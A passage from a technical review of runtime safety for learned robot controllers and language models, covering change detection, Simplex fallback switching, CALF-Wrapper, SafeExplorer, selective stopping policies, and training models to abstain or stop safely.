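An operator with many robots can also control the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of alarms that are false (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). Bates and colleagues prove that the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this rate on average for conformal p-values, even though the p-values share one calibration set. The procedure adjusts the threshold to the number of tests. To keep the rate at 10% across 1,000 episodes, it would flag a lone shifted episode only if its p-value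 were 0.0001 or less. With n normal episodes for calibration, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the operator would need at least 9,999 of them.

### Slow changes and risky tests

Averaging scores over several steps removes some false alarms but delays real ones. In the November study, averaging over 20 steps instead of using a single step's score raised AUROC from 0.93 to 0.97 at medium severity, but increased the delay from about 2 steps to 6. Those four extra steps may be too many for a drone near a wall, even if they are trivial for a slow delivery robot.

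Gradual drift lengthens the delay because the first changed transitions look almost normal. The classic cumulative sum (CUSUM) method can detect drift even when no single error stands out, because it adds up small deviations until their total crosses an alarm threshold. Suppose the normal error averages 0.10 and drift raises the average to 0.15. If the detector subtracts 0.12 from each error and sums the results, the total grows by about 0.03 per step and reaches a threshold of 0.6 after about 20 steps.

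CUSUM only works on a signal that the drift affects. When Mittag and colleagues applied it to the state readings under gradual drift, it scored 0.50 on LunarLander and 0.43 on Acrobot. PEDM, which uses prediction errors, scored 0.73 and 0.89 on the same tasks.

An agent can't detect some shifts until it acts differently. Nguyen and Huynh's agent therefore sends test pulses to individual actuators and compares each response with those predicted for a healthy and a weakened actuator. It detected 20% of hidden faults with up to two tests and 48% with up to four, compared with 9% and 13% for randomly chosen tests. In a separate experiment, detection ranged from 17% on a simulated humanoid to nearly 100% on a simulated swimmer. When the damage was mild, the test responses were hard to distinguish from noise.

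A test pulse to a joint may be harmless, but a robot may have to travel on an icy path to test it. If the delivery robot can observe only whether it falls, one fall is weak evidence of frost, since a robot on dry ground has an 18% chance of falling at least once in 20 trips. Requiring two falls in 20 trips lowers the false-alarm rate to 1.7%, but the robot then detects frost within those trips only 61% of the time, and only after falling at least twice. A robot that measures wheel slip can get evidence from every step, and could test for slip by braking gently on a flat, frosty stretch before it reaches the dangerous part of the path.

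## How does a fallback controller take over, and does it still work?

An alarm about changed dynamics is useful only if something safer can take control. The standard arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which engineers originally used to test new controllers on safety-critical machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that switches between a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, such as a learned policy, and a much simpler fallback, which often just brings the system to a halt. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) uses Simplex as the runtime safety layer in its research agenda for vehicles and robots that contain large AI models.

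This design is attractive because engineers need to verify only the fallback and the monitor, which are simple enough to analyse. The learned policy can be wrong in any way, provided that the monitor switches to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the system safe. Neural networks on general-purpose hardware respond with unpredictable delays, so Nesti and colleagues also switch to the fallback when the policy misses a deadline.

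### Switching while recovery is still possible

Consider a car that approaches a stationary obstacle, with full braking as its fallback. The brakes have to absorb the car's kinetic energy, ½mv², and friction absorbs μmg for every metre travelled, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 m/s². The mass cancels, and the stopping distance is

d = v² / (2μg)

At 10 metres per second on a dry road with μ = 0.7, a car needs 7.3 metres to stop. Braking prevents a collision if the obstacle is farther away than this, so the monitor can let the policy drive while that holds. If the monitor checks every 0.05 seconds, the car travels half a metre between checks, so the monitor must brake at 7.8 metres if the policy would otherwise continue towards the obstacle before the next check.

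Control engineers call the set of states from which a controller is certain to stabilise a system its region of attraction. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, derive a switching rule from this region for a delivery robot on a two-metre-wide pavement, which must stay within one metre of its planned path. Stability alone is not enough for them. A robot that is 0.9 metres from the path and heading away from it may eventually return, but only after crossing the one-metre limit. The monitor therefore needs a smaller set, R, of states from which the fallback recovers without breaking the limit on the way. Their rule is:

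use the learned policy if x′ is in R and t ≥ t₀ + T; otherwise use the fallback

Here x′ is the state predicted for the next control step if the system applies the policy's proposed action, t₀ is the time of the last takeover, and T is the minimum time the fallback keeps control.

For most robots there is no formula as simple as the one for braking, so engineers estimate R. An estimate that is too small makes the monitor intervene needlessly, while one that is too large can make it intervene too late. One classic tool is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases as the controller settles the system. Nesti and colleagues note that this method always gives a subset of the true region, so any error makes the monitor intervene too early rather than too late. They used it for a motor-driven pendulum. For a wheeled rover, whose hazards are hard to write as equations, they set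 limits on speed and distance from obstacles.

### Handing control back

The fallback keeps control for a minimum period T, known as the dwell time, so that it can settle the system before the policy takes over again. If the monitor returned control as soon as the system was back inside R, the policy would take over at the edge of R, probably repeat the action that caused the switch, and lose control to the fallback again a moment later. This rapid switching can destabilise a system even when each controller is stable on its own.

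A fixed dwell time has to be long enough for slow recoveries, so it is often longer than necessary. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, instead return control to the policy once the robot enters a second, smaller region. They calculate a Lyapunov function V(x) from the robot's distance to the path and its heading error, and define the region by V(x) ≤ αc. Here c marks the edge of a certified ellipse around the path, and α adds an optional margin. In their simulations, setting α to 0.8, 0.9 or 1 made no systematic difference.

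Neither rule checks whether the original cause has gone. If a robot slides off its line on ice, the fallback may bring it back, but the policy then regains control while still tuned to dry ground, and the robot may slide off again at once. After a dynamics shift, the monitor therefore needs a further condition for handing control back, such as a change detector's score returning to normal. Otherwise, the fallback may have to take over repeatedly, and it could fail each time. If each takeover succeeds with probability 0.97, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in 50 takeovers is 78%.

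### CALF-Wrapper

Simplex depends on knowing where the fallback works. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) avoids estimating this region by assuming that the fallback can reach the goal from every state. Its method, CALF-Wrapper, is meant to let a learned policy improve on the fallback while keeping the ability to reach the goal from every state. It relies on the policy's critic, a network trained alongside the policy to estimate how much reward will follow from each state. The policy and critic both stay fixed during deployment.

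The algorithm first stores the critic's value for the starting state as a reference. At every step it then does the following:

1. If the system is in the goal region, the fallback acts.
2. Otherwise, if the critic's value for the current state exceeds the reference by at least a threshold ν, the learned policy acts and the new value becomes the reference.
3. If the value has not risen enough, the learned policy still acts with probability ρₜ, which may start as high as 1 but shrinks towards zero over time. The reference stays the same.
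4. In all remaining cases, the fallback acts.

Once ρₜ is small, the policy keeps control mainly while it makes measurable progress. The random turns in step 3 allow for errors in the critic.

The guarantee needs three conditions. The critic's values must have an upper limit, which Malaniya and colleagues impose by clipping. The probabilities ρₜ must have a finite sum. The fallback must reach the goal region in the long run with probability at least 1 − ε from every starting state. The combined controller then also reaches it with probability at least 1 − ε.

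The proof shows that the learned policy eventually stops getting turns. Each turn granted in step 2 raises the reference by at least ν, and the reference can't exceed the critic's upper limit, so the number of these turns is finite. The number of random turns is also finite, with probability 1. After the last turn of either kind, the fallback acts alone and reaches the goal, as it would from any other state.

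This guarantee is about the long run. In the pendulum experiment, the limit is 0 and ν is about 0.0155. If the critic's first value were −200, the policy could take nearly 13,000 turns before using up its allowance, but an episode lasts only 200 steps. Under stronger assumptions about how quickly the fallback approaches the goal, Malaniya and colleagues also derive probability bounds on when the system reaches the goal and settles there.

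They tested the method on four simulated tasks, with 100 trials for each setting. The table gives results for three tasks with well-trained policies. In the setting they recommend, ρₜ starts at 1 and shrinks fast enough that random turns make up about 10% of an episode.

| Task | Fallback alone: return (goal reached) | Learned policy alone: return (goal reached) | CALF-Wrapper: return (goal reached) |
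|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373 (100%) | −341 (77%) | −203 (100%) |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | −763 (100%) | −625 (92%) | −481 (100%) |
| Underwater vehicle | −660 (100%) | −539 (100%) | −498 (100%) |

The combination had a higher average return than either part alone, even though the fallback supplied about 85% of the actions. In the fourth task, a robot can collect a moving treasure on the way to its goal. The fallback alone had an average return of −30, while the wrapper averaged 33 and again reached the goal in every trial. A looser setting, meant to give the learned policy at least 70% of the steps, had nearly the same average return as the wrapper's first setting, 34, but the robot was at its goal at the end of only 6% of trials.

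A poor policy reduces performance even when the guarantee holds. With a badly trained policy, the underwater vehicle still reached its goal in every trial under the recommended setting, but its return was −1,889, far worse than the fallback's −660.

Reaching a goal is also a narrow notion of safety. Malaniya and colleagues state that CALF-Wrapper has no mechanism for avoiding collisions or respecting other limits on the way, and they have not tested it on physical machines. Their experiments didn't change the dynamics either, but the proof indicates how a shift would affect the guarantee. Its only assumption about the critic is that the critic's values have an upper limit, so a critic that becomes misleading can't break the guarantee. In the experiments, adding random noise of 200 times the threshold ν to the critic's values lowered the return in some tasks, but the system still reached the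 goal every time. The guarantee does fail if the fallback no longer works. Suppose the goal is at the top of a ramp that the fallback can climb when it is dry but not when it is icy. On ice, the robot will stay at the bottom indefinitely unless the learned policy gets it up the ramp during its limited turns.

### The same brakes on ice

Simplex has the same weakness because engineers verify the fallback under the nominal dynamics. The shift that makes the learned policy unreliable may also shrink the region from which the fallback can recover, in which case the monitor switches too late even though it works as designed.

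The car needs 7.3 metres to stop from 10 metres per second on a dry road, but 51 metres on ice with μ = 0.1. A monitor that still uses the dry-road figure brakes 7.3 metres from the obstacle. The speed at impact is √(v² − 2μgx), where x is the distance available, so the car hits the obstacle at 9.3 metres per second, only 7% slower than when it started braking.

In their 2026 experiments, Jäger and colleagues certified two path-following fallbacks on a simplified robot model without wheel slip, then deliberately reversed the main controller's steering to force takeovers. When the simulator used the same simplified model, the robot stayed within one metre of its path in all 4,000 runs. In a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, it strayed by up to 3.3 metres under otherwise similar rules. On the physical robot, the largest deviation was 11.4 metres.

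In this case the dynamics differed from the certified model from the start, rather than changing during deployment. The experiment also doesn't separate errors in the monitor's prediction from a real reduction in what the fallbacks could do. It does show that a guarantee correctly proved for a model can fail badly on a robot that behaves somewhat differently.

### When a weak fallback is worse than none

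In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) found a case where an unreliable fallback was worse than none. Their method trains a walking robot in simulation, and a separate recovery controller takes over whenever the robot leaves a designated safe region. The main policy update excludes the recovery controller's actions, and the learner imitates them only when the recovery succeeded.

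On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, they kept the method and the takeover rule fixed and changed only the recovery controller. They graded each controller beforehand on 200 states in which the robot was about to fall. Without help, 88 to 97% of such states led to a fall within about 20 steps. The grade is the share of states from which the controller returned the robot to safety. Each training run then lasted 8 million steps, with these averages over ten runs:

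| Recovery controller's success rate | Falls during training | Steps per fall | Reward during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 9,634 | 830 | 636 |
| No recovery controller | 37,954 | 211 | 848 |
| 72% | 120,080 | 67 | 29 |
| 58% | 115,608 | 69 | 30 |

The best controller cut falls to about a quarter of those in unaided training. With the other two, falls roughly tripled and the robot hardly learned to walk. This is probably partly because the controller has to take over many times. If takeovers are independent, a controller that succeeds 97% of the time has a 74% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, while one that succeeds 72% of the time has a 4% chance. Daneshmand and colleagues also describe a vicious circle on Ant, a four-legged robot with an unreliable recovery controller. When a method only uses the controller to react to danger, the agent keeps returning to dangerous states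 and never learns to avoid them.

There is no universal success rate below which a fallback becomes harmful. On Ant, the recovery controller completed only 70 to 91% of its takeovers in a separate test, yet SafeExplorer used it to reduce training falls from about 37,600 to 866. Two other methods with the same controller had more than 50,000 falls each, so how training used the fallback mattered as much as the fallback itself.

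A poor takeover rule can also limit how much a good controller helps. An earlier rule on Walker2D measured danger on a badly chosen scale, so it often failed to detect that the robot's body was sinking. Across the runs with that rule, 61% of falls happened in episodes where the recovery controller never took over. Even the 97% controller reduced falls only to between 33,000 and 35,500 with this rule.

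These results concern falls during training under unchanged dynamics, so they don't show that a shift would have the same effect on a deployed robot. However, the policy trained with the best Walker2D controller scored 636 with the controller available and only 260 without it. This suggests that a policy can come to depend on its fallback, which would make it especially vulnerable if ice or damage disabled the fallback.

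SafeExplorer cut falls during training on Ant about 43-fold compared with the standard algorithm PPO, but training its recovery controller also involved thousands of falls. If all of those falls are counted against a single training run, the reduction is only twofold.

Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing a recovery controller from states in which it would realistically take over before relying on it. For a robot that may meet ice, the test should include icy conditions, since a 97% success rate on dry ground is no evidence of the success rate on ice.

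### Keeping the fallback valid

The simplest remedy is a larger margin. If the car's monitor always used the braking rule for ice, it would brake 51 metres before every obstacle, which would be safe on both surfaces. But the car would then have to drive slower than necessary on dry roads. With a clear view of 20 metres, the dry-road rule permits 16.6 metres per second and the ice rule only 6.3.

Jäger and colleagues added a margin by making their monitor predict further ahead, so that it switches earlier. Their original rule used a prediction one control step, or 0.05 seconds, ahead. They repeated the tests on the physical robot with longer predictions, on circles of three sizes. The table gives the largest deviation from the path; the limit was one metre.

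| Prediction horizon | Slower fallback | Faster fallback | Both fallbacks available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.4 m | 9.5 m | 10.8 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.7 m | 2.3 m | 2.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

A half-second horizon was enough in the realistic simulator, but on the robot only a 0.75-second horizon kept every configuration within the limit. A test on an urban track used a 0.6-second horizon with a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. The largest deviation in three runs was 0.41 metres, and the fallbacks intervened about once per run.

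The longer horizon adds a margin that was found by trial and error, so test results replace part of the original proof. The horizon may be too short on surfaces more slippery than those tested. Jäger and colleagues suggest including wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits in the certified model, which could make it possible to prove the margin instead of tuning it.

A more precise remedy is to compute a separate recovery region for each kind of situation. The 2026 system distinguishes situations by the curvature of the path ahead. Before deployment, the designers divide the range of possible curvatures into narrow bands. For each band, they divide the possible states into boxes and calculate bounds on where the fallback could take the robot from each box over 3.5 seconds. They keep a box if every possible trajectory stays within one metre of the path and enters the certified ellipse.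 Otherwise, they split it and try again. During operation, the monitor selects the bands that might apply and accepts only states that are safe in all of them.

The same idea applies to the car. If the monitor can establish that μ is at least 0.3, it can allow 17 metres for the car to stop from 10 metres per second, instead of the 51 metres needed on ice. If it can't rule out ice, it has to allow 51. The monitor can calculate the curvature of a planned path in advance, but it can't reliably determine a road's friction before the car is on it. It must estimate friction from sensors or, as some shields do, update its model of the dynamics as it goes.

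Even curvature is hard to estimate. Jäger and colleagues fit a circle to nearby points on the path. Using 30 points on each side smooths out noise but can underestimate sharp bends, which makes the monitor miss dangers. Using five follows bends closely but causes false alarms. They used 30 on the robot. During operation, each decision takes 0.028 milliseconds to compute on average and at most 4.1 milliseconds, within a control period of 50 milliseconds. Most of the computation is done beforehand and takes about 100 minutes on a laptop for each fallback. The method also covers only the range of conditions prepared in advance, so a set of regions for different curvatures, or even for different levels of friction, doesn't help with a broken wheel.

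A third remedy is to provide several fallbacks, so that the monitor can use one whose region still includes the current state. From 24 versions of a standard path-following controller, Jäger and colleagues chose one designed for 1 metre per second and one for 1.5. The slower one could recover from more states, while the faster one recovered sooner. In the simplified simulation, the main controller could stray an average of 0.44 metres before a takeover when both fallbacks were available, compared with 0.41 metres with only the slower one and 0.39 with only the faster one. Recovery took an average of 2.5 seconds with both, 2.8 with only the slower one and 2.3 with only the faster one.

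That gain is modest, and it added another switch that could go wrong. On the physical robot with a half-second horizon, each fallback alone respected the limit, but the pair exceeded it in three of 43 takeovers, all when the monitor switched directly to the faster controller. Both controllers also came from the same family and relied on the same model, so one unmodelled effect could invalidate both. Likewise, emergency steering is a poor backup for emergency braking on ice, because both need tyre grip. A fallback works better as a backup if it doesn't depend on the part of the dynamics that has changed. For example, the delivery robot can wait at home equally well in any frost, as long as it chooses to do so before setting out.

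### When stopping is dangerous

Some systems have no safe way to stop. In Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, a motor-driven arm balances a pole upright, and the pole would fall if the motor were switched off, so the fallback has to keep balancing it. A drone needs its rotors to stay in the air, and a walking robot in mid-stride has to finish its step. Daneshmand and colleagues' recovery controllers therefore steer the robot back to a standing position. These active fallbacks are more vulnerable to a dynamics shift than a parked robot is, because they need working motors and a reasonably accurate model of how the body responds.

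Stopping can also move the danger to other people. A car that halts in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and a delivery robot that stops on a narrow pavement can force a wheelchair user into the road. Frost affects all the robots in a neighbourhood at once, so a fallback that causes little trouble when one robot stops could block many pavements. If the condition lasts, a stopped robot also never finishes its task. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the shield stopped the agent safely in front of new obstacles, but the agent then stayed there.

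Slowing down is often a better first response, whether the designer fixes the rule in advance or the agent learns when to stop. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so at 3.8 metres per second the car can stop on ice in the same 7.3 metres that it needs on a dry road at 10 metres per second. The car can then keep moving, and the original braking rule is valid again. But slowing down also requires grip. On ice, the car needs about 44 metres to brake from 10 to 3.8 metres per second, so it has to start while the obstacle is at least 51 metres away.

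## Can an agent learn when to stop?

The detectors and backup controllers described so far are built separately from the policy. An agent can also learn from data when to stop. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) proves guarantees for such an agent under any dynamics shift, however large. The agent learns by imitating recordings of an expert, such as a human driver, instead of by maximising a reward.

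### Two kinds of recording

The agent has recordings of the same expert in both the training environment and the changed one. The training recordings contain the state and the expert's action at every step, while the others contain only the states. For example, a carmaker may have full sensor data from its own fleet, but only public dashcam footage from a new city. The footage shows where good drivers went but not how they used the wheel and pedals.

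From these recordings, the agent learns a selective policy, which consists of a policy π and a stopping time τ. Before each action, the stopping rule uses the history so far to decide whether to stop. If the agent completes all H steps of an episode, τ is H + 1. Goel and colleagues set two requirements, with a small tolerance ε:

- Completeness: in the training environment, the probability of stopping before the end of an episode is at most ε.
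- Soundness: in the new environment, the agent's expected cost before it stops is at most ε more than the expert's, with the same stopping rule applied to both.

An agent can be perfectly sound by never moving or perfectly complete by never stopping, so the difficulty is satisfying both requirements at once. When the cost measures safety violations, soundness limits how many more violations the agent causes than the expert.

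### How SeqRejectron works

Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, extends a method for single classifications that Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Perturbations*. The simplest version deals with deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state:

1. From a fixed collection of policies, keep every one that matches the expert's action at every step of the training recordings.
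2. Choose any of these candidates as the base policy.
3. Use the state-only recordings to choose a small set of other candidates as validators.
4. During deployment, follow the base policy as long as every validator would choose the same action, and stop at the first disagreement.

If the collection includes the expert's policy, that policy remains after the first step, so using every candidate as a validator would always stop the agent before it departed from the expert. But with thousands of candidates, at least one would probably stop the agent in almost any slightly unfamiliar state, even in the training environment. The validators should therefore be few enough that the agent doesn't stop too often, and chosen well enough that it doesn't stop too late.

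Suppose the delivery robot's state includes wheel slip and slope, and the training recordings show the expert driving at full speed on dry, nearly level paths. Three policies fit these recordings. Policy A always drives at full speed, B slows down when the wheels slip, and C slows down on steep slopes. The robot uses A as its base policy. Four state-only recordings from frosty hills show when B and C would first disagree with it:

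| Recording | B first disagrees with A | C first disagrees with A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 12 | Step 30 |
| 2 | Step 40 | Step 18 |
| 3 | Step 25 | Never |
| 4 | Step 9 | Step 22 |

If C is the only validator and the expert follows B, the robot stops too late in recordings 1, 3 and 4. If B is the only validator and the expert follows C, it stops too late only in recording 2. With both validators, it never stops too late. If the robot could have only one validator, it would do best to choose at random, picking B with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4. The expected share of late stops is then 3/16, or about 19%, whether the expert follows B or C.

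### Why a few validators are enough

If a share ρ of late stops is tolerable, about 1/ρ validators are enough, so 10% requires about ten. The proof treats the choice of validators as a game in which a challenger picks a candidate that might be the expert's policy and an opponent picks K validators. The challenger wins on a recording if its policy disagrees with the base policy before any validator does.

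Suppose first that the opponent knows the probability that the challenger picks each candidate. The opponent can then draw all K validators with the same probabilities. The challenger's pick and the validators are now K + 1 policies drawn in the same way, so on any recording each is equally likely to be the first to disagree. At most one can be strictly first, so the challenger wins with probability at most 1/(K + 1).

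The opponent doesn't actually know these probabilities, but by the minimax theorem of game theory, knowing the other side's probabilities in advance gives no advantage when both sides may choose at random. So there is a single random way to choose K validators that keeps the expected share of late stops at or below 1/(K + 1) for every candidate, including the expert's policy. In the example with one validator, this limit is 1/2, and the best random choice achieves 3/16. The limit doesn't depend on the number of steps, states or candidates.

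An individual draw can still be unlucky, so SeqRejectron draws several sets of validators and uses them all. For 95% confidence it draws seven.

### How many recordings it needs

Let m be the number of training recordings, n the number of state-only recordings, |Π| the number of policies in the collection and C the largest possible cost of an episode. The designer chooses a target η for the share of late stops and a permitted probability δ that the guarantee fails. Apart from a small computational error, the guarantee is:

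stopping rate in training ≤ 2Z/m

extra cost in the new environment ≤ C(η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n)

Here Z = (K + 1) ln|Π| + ln(5/δ), and K is the total number of validators, at most ⌈log₂(5/δ)⌉ × ⌈2/η⌉.

With 1,000 policies, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, K is 140 and Z is about 979. Given 40,000 recordings of each kind, the agent stops in at most 4.9% of training episodes, and its extra cost is at most 24% of C. The agent may perform much better than these limits.

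If m and n are equal and the designer chooses η well, both limits shrink in proportion to √(ln|Π|/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving them takes about four times as many recordings. The length of the task matters only if it raises C or requires a larger collection of policies. Applying the 2020 method separately at each step would need about H² times as many recordings, or 10,000 times as many for a task of 100 steps.

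When policies choose actions at random, checking whether they agree is too strict a test. For these policies, SeqRejectron adds up the squared Hellinger distance between the action probabilities of the base policy and each validator, and stops when any total exceeds a threshold θ. For probabilities p and q, this distance is 1 − Σ√(pq), which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the policies have no possible action in common. If one policy brakes with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.8, each step adds about 0.01. The number of recordings needed also grows faster as the allowed error shrinks. Under the proved bounds, halving the error takes about 32 times as many training recordings and 16 times as many state-only ones.

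### The lunar lander test

Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version on LunarLander. The training environment had no wind, while the new one had wind from one side and a stronger initial push. In each of 20 trials, the agent had 30 recordings of each kind and three validators, and the expert took over whenever it stopped. As they raised θ, takeovers quickly fell to nearly zero in the training environment but declined much more slowly in the wind. With θ = 2, the agent reliably detected the new conditions and rarely stopped in the old ones. Adding validators caused more takeovers, mainly in the wind, but the effect soon levelled off.

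This is encouraging evidence for the idea, but it does not test the guarantee. The validators were chosen by a heuristic instead of by solving the game, to keep the computation manageable. The threshold θ was also too high for the theorem to give a useful bound. The theorem limits the squared Hellinger distance between the agent's and the expert's behaviour before stopping to 3(θ + η). That distance cannot exceed 1, so the limit is informative only if θ is below 1/3.

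### What the assumptions exclude

The most restrictive requirement is recordings of the expert in the new environment. Without them, the algorithm cannot determine which disagreements will matter there. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that new data may cluster around a single case that a classifier gets wrong, even if each example looks normal by itself. The need for recordings rules out using the method for unexpected changes, such as the first icy morning or a robot's leg breaking during a task, because nobody has yet recorded the expert in those conditions. The method is better suited to planned changes, such as a move to a new city.

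The expert must also follow the same rule in both environments and choose actions from the recorded state. This excludes shifts that should change the action but don't change the state. If the robot's state doesn't show frost, the expert and the robot both take the short path even when it is frosty. The robot can then satisfy soundness perfectly while falling on one trip in ten, because the expert falls just as often.

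The basic guarantee assumes that the expert's policy is in the collection. Goel and colleagues relax this assumption, which weakens the guarantee. If even the best policy in the collection differs from the expert in a share Δ of episodes, an error on the order of √Δ remains, no matter how many recordings there are. A 1% mismatch leaves an error of roughly 10%, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The relaxed version also allows different experts in the two environments, as long as one policy in the collection closely matches both.

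Soundness covers only the cost incurred before the agent stops, so even a drone that switches off its rotors in mid-air can satisfy it. In a stricter version, the agent hands control to the expert and the cost of the whole episode counts, so the agent must not hand over a situation that the expert can't rescue. Goel and colleagues prove bounds for this version too, but it requires an expert who is ready to take over at any moment.

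Finally, completeness limits how often the agent stops only in the training environment. In the new one, the agent may stop on every trip, and sometimes it should. If the expert's state trajectories in the two environments differ by a total variation distance D, the stopping rate can rise by about D, plus a term for cases where the agent strays before its validators detect a problem. If the two sets of trajectories have nothing in common, D is 1 and the bound allows the agent to stop every time.

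### Asking for help instead

An agent can ask a live mentor for help instead of relying on advance recordings. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent must either keep asking forever or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often while its shortfall in avoiding catastrophe approaches zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this result to agents that also have to earn reward. Its algorithm mostly follows an ordinary learning method and asks for help in unfamiliar situations.

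Learning when to ask for help is hard in practice. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) studied agents that master their training tasks alone and can ask an expert for help only after the environment has changed. To simulate this during training, the researchers used the trained agent as the expert and a deliberately undertrained one as the agent needing help. Across 19 environments, none of 23 methods was consistently best, and all fell well short of a near-optimal rule trained with access to the test conditions.

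### Too often or too late

Even an agent that knows its exact chance of success must decide how low that chance can fall before it stops. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) analyse a rule under which a language model stops once the expected reward from continuing falls below the reward for stopping. They prove that, with exact estimates, this rule does at least as well on average as always continuing.

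The rule can still stop too early, because it ignores the possibility of stopping later. Suppose a task has a 40% chance of success, worth 1, while stopping is worth 0.5. The rule stops immediately, because 0.4 is less than 0.5. But if one more step would reveal whether the task will succeed, taking that step before deciding is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Davidov and colleagues call this the "option value of waiting". For a robot, though, the extra step may itself be dangerous. If it carried a 30% chance of an accident, with an accident worth 0, its value would fall from 0.7 to 0.49, slightly less than the value of stopping at once.

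The rule helped in experiments where a small network estimated the chance of success while a language model was still working on a mathematics problem. Phi-3 solved 16% of a set of olympiad problems. When it was allowed to abandon 90% of its attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% under simpler stopping rules.

### Training a language model to fall back

Two more studies from 2026 make the fallback part of what the policy learns. Neither mainly tested changes in dynamics, so they are evidence about learning to stop rather than about coping with such changes.

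In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a model a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate amount c for a fallback, such as answering "I don't know". Maximising the expected reward is a brittle way to train such a model. If early attempts succeed 20% of the time and the reward for a fallback is 0.4, falling back has twice the expected reward of an attempt, so the model falls back more often and makes fewer attempts from which it could improve. As the probability of falling back approaches 1, the gradient, which determines the size of each training update, shrinks towards zero and the model gets stuck.

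Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

(1 − c) log(probability of success) + c log(1 − probability of error)

The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rare, so training keeps pushing the policy to solve the task. For example, a simple policy might have one adjustable score per outcome, fall back 98% of the time, and succeed and err 1% of the time each. With c = 0.4, the gradient for the success score is about 0.006 under expected reward and 0.59 under GracefulRL. This advantage applies to the exact gradient. In practice, the algorithm estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts, and if all of them are fallbacks, the update is zero.

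The new formula also changes which behaviour is optimal. Suppose an attempt at some task succeeds 10% of the time and c is 0.8. Expected reward is highest if the model never attempts the task, but the GracefulRL objective is highest if it attempts the task 22% of the time, which leads to an error 20% of the time. A designer who needs fewer errors than that on such tasks can't rely on the objective alone.

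The experiments confirmed that expected reward is brittle. In a maze with an easily reached safe square, a standard algorithm learned to go there every time for every tested c of 0.3 or more, but almost never went there with c = 0.1. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, a GracefulRL model was compared with the same model instructed always to attempt an answer. Its most cautious setting reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. Since the model that always attempted an answer was right at most 21% of the time, at least a third of the answers the cautious version gave were wrong.

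The game of Minesweeper is closer to control, because revealing a mine ends the game and cannot be undone. Avoiding every mine without finishing the board counted as a fallback. A model trained on boards that take 8 moves then played 500 boards meant to take 12:

| Training | Success | Error | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
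| GracefulRL, c = 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% |
| Expected reward, c = 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The model trained only for success made most of its errors late in the game, when a risky move was its only remaining chance of a reward. Arora and colleagues suggest that c = 0.5 also improved success because caution led to boards that were easier to finish.

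Other work suggests caution about such gains. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent advantage of training models to abstain comes largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports that results from reinforcement learning were inconclusive and varied between training runs. It notes that the signal can also disappear when every sampled response is an answer, because changing the penalty for answering then shifts all the rewards equally, and the usual step of subtracting the average reward cancels the change.

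### Training a robot to hold still

A robot that stops in the middle of a task also needs to know what to do next. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They let the original policy begin a prohibited task, then handed control to a version trained not to perform it. Some versions that refused to turn on a stove when they had control from the start turned it on in nearly every episode when they took over partway through. Others left a task unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was holding.

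Their method, SAFI, replaces every action in demonstrations of the prohibited task with an instruction to keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it is. The robot learns these responses alongside the original actions for permitted tasks. The table shows average results after a takeover in three groups of simulated tasks. Physical incidents include dropped objects. The last column gives the share of episodes in which commands reached the controller's limits.

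| Policy | Prohibited task completed | Physical incidents | Commands at limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7% | 12.1% | 0% |
| Trained away from the demonstrated actions | 12.2% | 16.3% | 100% |
| Trained to return to its starting position | 11.6% | 4.1% | 0% |
| SAFI | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

In the two groups where Liu and colleagues tested each part of the method separately, SAFI still completed 96.9% and 93.1% of permitted tasks, compared with 99.2% and 94.2% for the original policy. It completed none without the demonstrations of permitted tasks, and it almost always carried on with the prohibited task when the holding examples were removed.

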